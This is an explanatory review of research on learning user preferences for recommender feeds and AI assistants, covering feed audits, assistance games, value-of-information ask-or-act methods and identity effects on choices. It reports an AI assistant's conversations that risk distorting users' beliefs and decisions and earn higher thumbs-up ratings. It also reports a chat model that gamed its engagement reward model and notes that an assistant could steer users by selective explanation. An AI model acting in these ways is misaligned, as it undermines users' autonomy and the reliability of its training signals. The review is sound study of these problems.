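A platform can only look for indirect signs of p. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish. The same is true if many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break. The platform can also ask users how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they actually stayed.

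The model assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions like this can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The assumption is easy to accept when someone eats a whole bag of crisps and feels ill. It is more doubtful when someone enjoys an evening of comedy clips and then feels guilty, because the mistake may be the guilt rather than the watching.

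### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that people said they wanted. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told to compare the two feeds. The final data consisted of 1,730 responses from 806 people, some of whom took part more than once.

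Participants answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets.

Both differences are small, and the first favours the algorithm, so the audit doesn't show that people disliked their feeds. But Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. That extra time seems to have added little stated value, and for political tweets the stated value was lower.

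The political tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, the ones it chose were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. This may be why participants liked the political tweets less, although the study didn't test this. The study also didn't record which tweets each participant would have clicked on, so it can't show that the same person engaged with a tweet and then rejected it.

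Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feeds also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other, so ranking by what people say they want could reinforce the views they already hold.

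This looks different from the Facebook result, where people's stated preferences were less biased than their feeds. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect wouldn't remove it. But the simulation had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if more were available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

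### How young adults would build a news feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared how Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with Facebook posts and what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts came from low-quality sources (untrustworthy, conspiratorial or extremely partisan).

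Of the 48 people who started the survey, 20 completed everything and were included in the analysis. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more.

The study's design made a gap of this kind likely. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap rather than how common it is. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality type of post but gave that type one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone who valued all the posts about equally could easily qualify.

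In the second part of the study, each participant chose one of three fictional users and built a feed for them from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking less than random feeds did (Cohen's d = −0.669, a medium-sized difference). Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and most talked about accuracy or about showing more than one side.

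The young adults' feeds also contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, which seems to conflict with the Twitter simulation. The different tasks may explain this. Twitter users rated one tweet at a time for themselves, and nobody asked them whether the feed as a whole was balanced. The young adults were designing a whole feed for someone else, and people may want more balance in other people's reading than in their own.

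Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a company that needed to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable.

### When stated preferences mislead

Those last two participants show that people can want something without being able to recognise it, which is one weakness of stated preferences. A system that relied on the posts they chose would have given them the opposite of what they asked for.

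Survey answers can also be aspirational, since it is easier to say you want long articles about foreign policy than to spend half an hour reading one. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers by having people build feeds for fictional users, but this made the answers less informative about the participants.

People can also answer surveys carelessly. The Twitter survey took about 30 minutes and asked the same questions about each of roughly 20 tweets. The researchers excluded about one in seven completed surveys because the respondents failed attention checks. Most in-app surveys have no such checks.

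Behaviour can correct some of these errors. If someone says they want foreign policy articles but has ignored every one for six months, the system should give the statement less weight. Behaviour is the better evidence when people choose slowly, know their options and soon find out whether they chose well. When a choice is quick or tempting, asking is usually better, provided the question is about something specific the person has already experienced.

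Platforms can also survey a sample of users to learn which behaviours go with satisfaction, then apply the result to everyone, as *The Inversion Problem* suggests. Clicking on an article is more automatic than reading to the end, so a headline that gets many clicks but few complete reads probably appeals more to impulse. Search engines already make a similar correction. People tend to click on the top results even when better ones are further down, so engineers used eye-tracking studies to measure this habit and allow for it.

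### Thumbs-up ratings and repeat use of assistants

Mindless scrolling is probably less of a problem for assistants, because a conversation stops unless the user types something. In an extension of their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive system, though a tempting preview can reactivate it. Suggested follow-up questions in a chat might have the same effect as a tempting preview.

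Session length is an even worse guide to what users want for assistants than for feeds. A person who needs nine messages to fix a spreadsheet formula has engaged more but benefited less than someone who gets a working formula at once. Repeat use is better evidence, but people may return because the last answer failed or because they have come to depend on the assistant.

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, because the user is giving a verdict. But users usually give it within seconds of reading a reply and before acting on it, so it can have the same weaknesses as a click. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. Fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations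 were severe cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline.

In a group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many then told Claude they regretted it. One wrote "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they will have missed people who came to regret a message after the conversation ended.

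The ratings don't prove that users approved of something bad for them. In most cases the researchers measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and people may rate emotional conversations more generously for other reasons. Some users may sincerely want to hand over a decision, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a developer who trained a model to earn more thumbs-up could end up encouraging these conversations. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) makes the same argument about comparisons collected within a single session, which it says favour replies that feel supportive at the time over those that help in the long run.

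Meta has trained chat models specifically for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The trials show that developers can get people to chat more, but measuring engagement can't show whether users were glad they did.

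Even engagement was hard to predict from user data. Nie and colleagues found signals such as emoji reactions too noisy to be the main training target, so they relied mostly on trained annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12's replies as better more than 70% of the time, yet engagement fell. Version 12 had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that didn't appeal to users. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign.

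One way to avoid reading too much into users' reactions is to ignore the unclear ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from how users respond to its answers. Before scoring a user's response, a language model checks whether it is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, settling for an answer and thanks for the effort don't count. This check discards a lot of data, but it keeps the system from treating politeness as satisfaction. It doesn't filter out verdicts that are clear but premature, such as enthusiastic thanks for a message the user hasn't sent yet. The assistant would have to ask later how the message was received.

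## How can preferences be inferred from dialogue, and when should an assistant ask?

An assistant can ask users what they want, but each question takes up their time, and some produce no useful answer. Someone booking a restaurant will put up with one question about the time, but probably not six about the lighting and the wine list. The assistant therefore has to judge which questions are worth an interruption. It also has to deal with users who don't yet know enough to have a preference.

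### Assistance games

The standard formal model of this situation is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines one version as a game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a set of parameters, θ (theta), that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior over the possible values of θ, and each player sees what the other does.

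Because the assistant and the user share the same reward, the assistant gains nothing by acting on a wrong guess about θ. It therefore has a reason to learn more about θ, and the user has a reason to help. To get better bookings, for example, a traveller might mention that she would pay £100 to avoid changing planes. The theory needs no separate rule about when to ask, because asking a question is an action whose benefits and drawbacks the assistant can weigh like those of any other.

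The assistant also needs to predict what the user would say or do under each value of θ. With that prediction, the game becomes a single-player decision problem in which θ is hidden. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas the paper's own environment has about 10^400.

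*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a user and an assistant who play a game repeatedly while both are still learning. Its algorithms guarantee that their average reward will approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. Halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from that level takes about four times as many rounds if the two start with an agreed code that links the user's actions to ways the assistant could behave, and about 16 times as many if they don't. People and language models already share a rough code of this kind because both use ordinary language.

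### Goals written as sentences

The designer of a grocery assistant can't list in advance every cake a customer might want. In *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) instead let the set of possible goals change during the conversation. A shopper might start with the goal "buy cake ingredients". After some questions, this becomes "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and the shopper adds "don't buy dairy". A goal is removed once the right items are in the cart. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has met.

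Their method, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), keeps a list of candidate sets of goals, written as sentences. After each exchange it goes through four steps:

1. A language model reads the latest messages and writes new candidates or refines old ones.
2. The model compares candidates two at a time and picks the one that better fits the conversation. It can also call both likely or both unlikely.
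3. The program turns each candidate's wins and losses into a score and drops those that lose too often.
4. The model chooses an action, such as searching the shop, adding an item or continuing to talk, based on the candidates with high enough scores.

The score is (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2), where each outright win or loss counts as 2. The assistant acts on a candidate only if its score is at least 85%. Three wins and no losses give 7/8, or 87.5%, which is enough. If the candidate then loses once, its score falls to 70%, and it needs five more wins to get back to 85%.

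This score measures only how often a candidate beats the others on the list, not the probability that it is right. The best candidate can therefore score above 85% even if none of them mentions a guest's nut allergy. GOOD can add the allergy later if something in the conversation leads the model to propose it.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten simulated shoppers and four simulated owners of a household robot, each played by a language model from a written profile. People recruited online rated GOOD's finished shopping carts at 75%, compared with 65% for those of an assistant that worked from the full transcript without a list of goals. On the robot tasks, the ratings were 63% and 44%, and the assistant without a list often got stuck repeating questions or useless actions as the transcript grew. GOOD took about 14 minutes per robot task, compared with four for the other assistant.

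These tests used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now outdated. A simpler version of GOOD, which asks the model for the most likely goals, gave no improvement on the shopping task with the reasoning model o4-mini, according to an automated judge. Newer models may therefore benefit less from an explicit list of goals. The list could still be useful to the user, who can read it and cross out a wrong goal, which is much harder to do with a model's activations.

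### Letting a language model question the user

Unlike real people, simulated shoppers never get bored and always have a profile to answer from. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) worked with real people in an earlier study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They tested whether GPT-4 could learn more about someone by asking questions than by reading what the person chose to write. They called the questioning approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE.

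The study had 388 participants and three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which articles a person would want to read, when they would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept. Each participant first spent up to five minutes giving GPT-4 information. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others answered GPT-4's yes-or-no questions, answered its open-ended questions, or judged examples it had made up, such as an article on fusion cuisine. Participants then judged a new set of cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 had assigned to their answers.

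Questioning participants produced better final predictions than having them write a paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and did better in seven of ten when the researchers also gave credit for learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in every task, although the difference in the task about stealing bread could have been due to chance. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less.

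One reason for the result is that people described their own preferences badly. In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Someone who sees a specific case can notice an exception they didn't think of when they wrote the rule.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, found a similar problem with news articles. They asked people to rank ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, by how much each mattered, but these rankings poorly predicted which articles they chose. Their system, OPEN, predicted choices better by keeping a probability distribution over how much weight the person gave each feature and updating it with Bayes' rule after every answer.

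OPEN also calculated how much each possible comparison between two pairs of features could be expected to reduce its uncertainty, and picked the one with the largest expected reduction. A language model then turned that comparison into a readable question with example articles. With about 40 people in each condition, this method predicted choices better than letting GPT-4 invent its own comparisons. GPT-4's open-ended questions also drew complaints, including from one user who said the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'".

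Both studies gave the assistant a fixed five minutes, so neither tested whether it could tell when to stop asking. OPEN's rule for choosing questions doesn't provide a stopping point either, because almost any question reduces uncertainty a little.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better an assistant can expect to do with the answer to a question than without it. Suppose a user asks for "something good to read about tennis". From past conversations, the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance he wants match reports and a 30% chance he wants to improve his own serve. The right kind of article is worth 10 to him and the wrong kind nothing.

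If the assistant acts at once, it should send a match report, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If it asks and he answers clearly, it will send the right article, which is worth 10. A clear answer therefore adds 3 on average, and the assistant should ask if the time and annoyance of the question would take away less than that.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available action. To value a question, the assistant considers each possible answer, updates its probabilities as if it had heard that answer, and finds the best action it could then take. It averages the values of those actions, weighting each by how likely the answer is:

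Value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The assistant asks the question whose benefit most exceeds the user's effort in answering it, and acts if no question is worth the effort. The benefit depends on how ambiguous the request is and how much is at stake. A rule such as "ask until 90% confident" ignores both the stakes and the user's effort, so an assistant following it would ask as many questions for a guessing game as for a medical diagnosis.

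Dong and colleagues tried their rule on both of those, as well as on choosing flights and shopping online. A language model supplied the probabilities and predicted the user's answers. Across different penalties for asking a question, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task. They set the penalties and rewards themselves, but a real assistant would have to guess how much a user minds being interrupted.

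The tennis reader may also misunderstand the question or answer carelessly. If his answer is right 90% of the time, whichever article he wants, the value of the question falls from 3 to 2. If it is right only 70% of the time, the value falls to zero. In that case, the answer "match reports" makes the assistant more confident in the match report it already planned to send. The answer "my serve" makes the two readings equally likely, so changing the plan gains nothing. Asking reduces the assistant's uncertainty on average but doesn't improve its choice of article.

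A question can also resolve uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. The assistant might not know whether the user plays indoors or outdoors, but if the best article on serving is the same for both, asking only wastes his time.

The expected information gain of a question is the amount of uncertainty its answer is expected to remove, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose an assistant is ordering a cake for someone who is equally likely to want lemon or orange, and the right flavour is worth 10 to them and the wrong one 9. Asking which they want gains one bit, but it raises the expected value of the order by only 0.5, from 9.5 to 10.

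Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the person is allergic to nuts. A nut cake would be worth 10 to someone without the allergy and −200 to someone with it, while a nut-free cake would be worth 8 to either. Asking about the allergy gains only 0.29 bits. Without asking, the assistant should order the nut-free cake, which is worth 8. If it asks first, the expected value rises to 9.9, so the question is worth 1.9, nearly four times as much as the question about flavour. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the flavour first.

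### Acting first and accepting corrections

The calculation so far treats the first article as final, but in a conversation the user can often say "no, I meant my own serve". Suppose a correction takes 3 units of his time and effort, including the time he spent on the wrong article, and a question takes 1.

| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts, with no chance of correction | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
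| Asks first | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Acts, and the user corrects any mistake | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) | 9.1 |
| Acts, and the user misses one mistake in five | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.8 × (10 − 3) | 8.68 |

Acting first is slightly better than asking here, because correcting the assistant takes him three times as much effort as answering a question, but he needs to do it only 30% of the time. This is why an assistant can usually draft a letter without asking and let the user object. Once it has sent the letter or bought a ticket, a mistake may be very expensive or impossible to correct, so it should ask more readily before taking such actions.

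The last row matters when the user knows less than the assistant. A tennis fan will notice at once that he has the wrong kind of article, but someone who asked for a tax calculation may never find out that the assistant misunderstood, so their silence is weak evidence that the answer was right.

The assistant may also be able to cover both readings in one reply. If a message with both a match report and a serving guide is worth 9 to either kind of user, asking a question is better only if its burden on the user is less than 1.

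### REVOIR's ask-or-act rule

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this reasoning into a method for language models called REVOIR. It requires no additional training. One of their examples is the question of who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with a 1947 film, a 1994 remake and several television versions. REVOIR handles such a question as follows:

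1. A language model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user means, such as "the 1947 film" or "the 1994 remake". On later turns it can keep, drop or replace them.
2. The model scores how well each hypothesis fits the conversation from 0 to 10, and the program scales the scores so that they add up to 1.
3. To value acting, the model drafts an answer and rates it under each hypothesis. The program averages the ratings using the weights from step 2. If the user can make corrections, it adds the expected value of a second attempt.
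4. To value asking, the model drafts five questions. For each one, it predicts what the user would reply under each hypothesis, updates the weights, and rates the answer it would then give. The program averages these ratings and subtracts the cost of reading the question and replying.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it answers.

A plain language model answers the same question without such a calculation. GPT-5.4-mini gave only the 1947 actor, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed four versions. On a set of similarly ambiguous questions, reasoning models generally asked clarifying questions less often when they were allowed to think for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they had understood the question.

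The main test of preferences was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an assistant makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The table shows the share of preferences each method satisfied for people whose profiles it had not seen.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 29% | 0 |
| Plain agent that reasons before acting | 37% | 2.4 |
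| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences in advance | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for people whose profiles were among its examples, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned model. Its advantage ranged from 13 to 15 percentage points, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Even the version that knew every preference satisfied only about two thirds of them, so much of the remaining shortfall came from poor planning.

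REVOIR's results depend on how it represents preferences as well as on the ask-or-act rule. In the results above, it gave each possible preference its own probability. Another version gave probabilities to complete profiles, and without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than the plain agent. Separate probabilities let the assistant become sure about the milk while it is still unsure about the drinks, whereas with complete profiles it has to find one that gets everything right.

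REVOIR stopped after about two questions in the kitchen because it estimated that another answer would add almost nothing. The penalty for burdening the user had little effect, since the researchers set it so low that a question only had to raise the expected share of satisfied preferences by 0.05 percentage points to be worth asking. Given the gap between 56% and 66%, some of REVOIR's estimates were probably too low.

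The ambiguous questions are a cleaner test of the rule, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that differed only in maximising information gain. Using the small model Llama-3.1-8B and a generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.553 for correctness, while the other version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The possible range was narrow, since answering immediately scored 0.49 and an agent that had seen the right answer scored 0.62.

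REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers. With a medium allowance, the number fell from 4.0 to 1.7, while it rose from 5.3 to 5.7 for the version that maximised information gain. When corrections were possible, that version's answers were slightly better than REVOIR's, but it used 6.9 questions and corrections in total, compared with REVOIR's 3.1.

A drawback of REVOIR is that it looks only one question ahead. Suppose a flight request leaves the day and the airport open, each with two equally likely options. The right combination is worth 10, any other is worth nothing, and each question subtracts 3. Booking immediately has an expected value of 2.5. One answer raises this to 5, but the gain of 2.5 is smaller than the deduction of 3, so a one-step rule books immediately. Asking both questions would be worth 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than the 2.5 from booking immediately.

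Language models simulated all the users in these experiments, and each simulated user had exact preferences. To check the simulation, nine people read conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where the simulated user had rejected the answer. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than simulated ones, sometimes because they don't notice that an answer doesn't fit what they meant.

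REVOIR still did well when one reply in five was a brush-off such as "Just go with your best guess," but that test doesn't cover a user who gets irritated and leaves. In the question-answering experiments, REVOIR's penalty depended on the length of messages, not their number, so it could ask a string of short questions without penalty.

### Training models to ask

REVOIR simulates several conversations before each reply, and in one comparison it used about four to eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the plain agent. Training a model to recognise when to ask would avoid most of that extra computation.

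Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model with two extra rewards. The first depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, which taught the model to ask useful questions. The second encouraged the model to ask about ambiguous requests and penalised it for asking about clear ones. On questions about financial tables, the model asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones before this training, and on 87% and 26% afterwards.

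That is a big improvement, but clear requests are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of requests are ambiguous, as in that dataset, about three in five of the trained model's questions would still go to people whose requests were already clear.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for questions that made the user's true goal seem more probable. Across five agents that use software tools, this method raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task on average. Their reward measures progress towards the whole goal, including parts that may not affect the next action. Li, Wu and Meng's reward is closer to the value of information because it measures the effect on the answer.

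Deng and colleagues also had to make their simulated user less helpful. When it revealed the whole goal in response to a vague question, the model could earn the reward without learning to ask good questions. They replaced it with one that gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Real users probably fall somewhere between the two.

### Users who have not formed a preference

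An assistance game assumes that the user knows θ. But a first-time hiker who asks for boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, even though it affects where she can safely walk in the boots. If the assistant asks how deep she wants the lugs, she can only guess. Her guess is unrelated to what would suit her, so by the earlier calculation asking has no value.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) introduces CoPref, a model of users based on the idea that people construct preferences as they go along. A CoPref user starts with preferences about only a few features of a product and forms others during the conversation. The model sorts features using a distinction that economists drew in the 1970s, and the kind of feature determines which of the assistant's actions will help.

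| Kind of feature | What the user needs | What the assistant should offer | Example for boots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Nothing, as she already knows what she prefers | A question | Price |
| Experience | To see some options before she knows what she likes | Examples | How bulky they look |
| Credence | Technical knowledge | An explanation | Lug depth |

Examples and explanations can also bring out preferences about search features, but a question alone never works for the other two kinds.

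Saracay and colleagues studied 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. The assistant asked for each person's preferences on ten features, including price, neckline and material. People could answer, or say they were unsure and request either examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

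Every feature except gender fell into different categories for different people, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining. It has to detect when a particular user is unsure, or give them an easy way to say so.

The study shows that many people want help before they answer, but it is weaker evidence of whether the help worked. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, and some participants might have written one if the assistant had simply asked again. A better test would be whether people who had seen the explanation were happier with their sweater a month later.

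### CoShop

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which language models recommend products to simulated CoPref users. It covers clothes, films and books, with 100 users for each. Each user is based on a real person's purchase or rating history, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The assistant can talk with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one based only on the features it has formed preferences about. The assistant succeeds if the user picks the target.

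The highest success rate among the five models in any category was 56%, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. The best results for films and books were 46% and 20%, both from GPT-4.1-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time on average when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to hold a conversation. Finding products was clearly not Sonnet's main difficulty, though newer models may do better.

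Some of that fall would have occurred even with users who could answer every question, because five turns are too few to cover dozens of features. Saracay and colleagues separated the two effects by testing GPT-5.2 with users who needed only a question or a mention to state a preference. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with these users and 27.7% of the time with ordinary CoPref users.

The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none offered a technical explanation without being asked, even though their instructions summarised the theory of search, experience and credence features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the user had already said. It also ended 37% of conversations after two turns to search the catalogue, when it needed more information about the user instead.

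Users often failed to recognise the right item. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations for 65% of the clothes shoppers, but only 56% chose it. GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of items during the conversation with complete ones from the catalogue. But a list of every feature might overwhelm real shoppers. The simulated user reads all of it and forms a preference about every feature mentioned, except those that need a technical explanation.

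CoShop's exact scores depend on how it sorts features into the three kinds. It compares the target with the person's past purchases. A feature counts as a search feature if the person chose it more often than its frequency in the catalogue would suggest, and as a credence feature if it is rare. This makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 book users, presumably because any one author wrote very few of the books. Most readers can name authors they like without a technical explanation, so the low scores for books may exaggerate how much explaining real readers need.

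### Explaining can also steer

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that CoPref simplifies by assuming that a single example or explanation is enough to form a preference, and that the preference never changes. Real users may need to see several boots before they realise they should ask about the soles, and may change their minds after trying a pair on. Both assumptions make the simulated users easier to help than real ones.

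CoShop also fixes the right answer before the conversation starts. The simulated hiker may not know her preferred lug depth, but the target boots already determine it. Any explanation of lug depth will reveal that preference, so an explanation can never lead her to the wrong one. A real hiker's preference can depend on what the assistant explains and how. If it describes how well deep lugs grip mud but doesn't mention that they make the boots heavier, she will probably end up wanting deep lugs. An assistant run by a shop could steer her towards expensive boots this way without saying anything false.

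GATE offers limited reassurance that questioning people does not shift their judgements. Li, Tamkin and their coauthors found no sign of a shift when they compared people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had written a paragraph. But they compared groups, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. GPT-4's task was also to ask questions, and nothing in that task favoured particular answers.

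An assistant can't avoid this influence by saying nothing, since the hiker would then choose by colour and price. Her final choice doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate, because she would sincerely prefer the deep lugs either way. The assistant can at least give the main drawback of each option along with its advantage.

It can also ask about her goal instead of the feature. Even if she knows nothing about lugs, she knows whether she will be walking on muddy hills or gravel paths, and the assistant can work out a suitable depth from that. The question is easy to answer, and asking it this way makes it harder for the assistant to steer her. She would still have to trust the assistant's reasoning, so it should tell her that it chose deep lugs because of the mud. Then she will know that she may need different boots if her plans change.

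## How can one user's several roles be represented?

A person may answer an assistant's questions differently depending on which part of her life she has in mind. Psychologists have studied this by getting people to think about one of their identities and then offering them a choice. *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) describes two such experiments, which Shafir ran with Robyn LeBoeuf.

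One experiment used the tension many undergraduates feel between studying and socialising. Half the students answered a short survey about campus social life, and the other half answered one about political issues, which was meant to make them feel more like scholars. All of them then made the same hypothetical choices between serious and lighter options, such as *The Economist* or *Cosmopolitan*. Students who had answered the political survey picked the serious options significantly more often, but only if they identified strongly with the role.

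The other experiment involved people born in East Asia who had lived in the United States for about 16 years on average. Half received everything in Chinese and answered questions about Chinese landmarks, while the rest received everything in English and answered questions about American ones. The English group made more stereotypically American choices, such as preferring an unusual car colour to a traditional one. Because the language changed along with the questions, either could have caused the difference.

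LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010), in *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, found similar shifts between roles such as student and family member. They also found that people were less satisfied with a choice if they later used or evaluated it with a different identity in mind. People often ask an assistant for something in one role and use it in another. A manager who books a family holiday from her desk may choose an efficient itinerary with a 6 a.m. flight, then regret it as a parent at the airport. The assistant should give more weight to the role in which she will take the holiday.

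### Choices about money

In *Social Identity and Preferences*, Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2007) asked roughly half of 71 Harvard students of Asian descent about their families' languages and history in the United States, and the rest about meal plans and cable television. Each student then made 46 choices, for real money, between a smaller sum and a larger one a week later. Students who had answered the family questions took the earlier sum 13% of the time, compared with 26% for the others. In choices involving smaller amounts, the typical interest rate they needed to wait a week was 2.1%, compared with 8.8% for the others. The family questions made no significant difference among white students.

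A second experiment, at Temple University and the University of Michigan, had less consistent results. Questions about race made black students with long-standing American roots more patient, but had no effect on black students from immigrant families. The increase in patience was large at Michigan but small and not significant at Temple, and Benjamin and colleagues had tested many hypotheses, so it could be due to chance. Questions about gender had no significant effect on anyone's patience or willingness to take risks.

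The effect of black American identity was toward patience, although some writers had argued that this identity encourages impatience. An assistant that used a stereotype to predict how a role would change someone's choices could easily get the direction wrong. It could also predict a change where there is none, as the results for gender show.

These experiments rely on priming, in which a small cue brings an idea to mind and changes what people do next. Several well-known priming results have failed to replicate, and *Priming in Economics* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2016) discusses objections to the method. So it is unclear how much a few survey questions can change people's choices.

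But the case for representing roles doesn't depend on priming. A woman needs different dishes when she cooks for her toddler, whatever her mood. The priming experiments suggest that roles may also affect choices when a person's needs haven't changed so obviously.

### Why an average fails

Suppose the woman cooks equally often for her toddler son and for herself. On a heat scale from 0 to 10, his food is a 1 and hers is a 9. A curry at the average heat of 5 would be too hot for him and too bland for her.

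Many prediction systems produce this average because they are trained to minimize squared error, which is the square of the gap between the prediction and what happened. A prediction of 5 is wrong by 4 every night, so its squared error is always 16. A prediction of 9 is exactly right on half the nights and wrong by 8 on the others, so its squared error averages 32. The system therefore predicts 5, even though she never uses that heat.

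Storing both numbers helps only if the system can tell which one applies. If it guesses the role correctly with probability p, its average squared error is 64 × (1 − p). Using the average of the two numbers gives an error of 16, so storing both improves predictions only if the system guesses the role correctly more than 75% of the time.

### Matrix factorisation

Recommender systems face the same problem with user vectors, the lists of numbers that represent people's tastes. Matrix factorisation, a standard way to produce these vectors, starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the table is empty because each user has rated only a small fraction of the items.

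The system gives every user and every item a vector of the same length. It predicts a user's rating of an item by taking the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For example, a user with the vector (2, −1) and a dish with the vector (3, 1) have an inner product of 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5.

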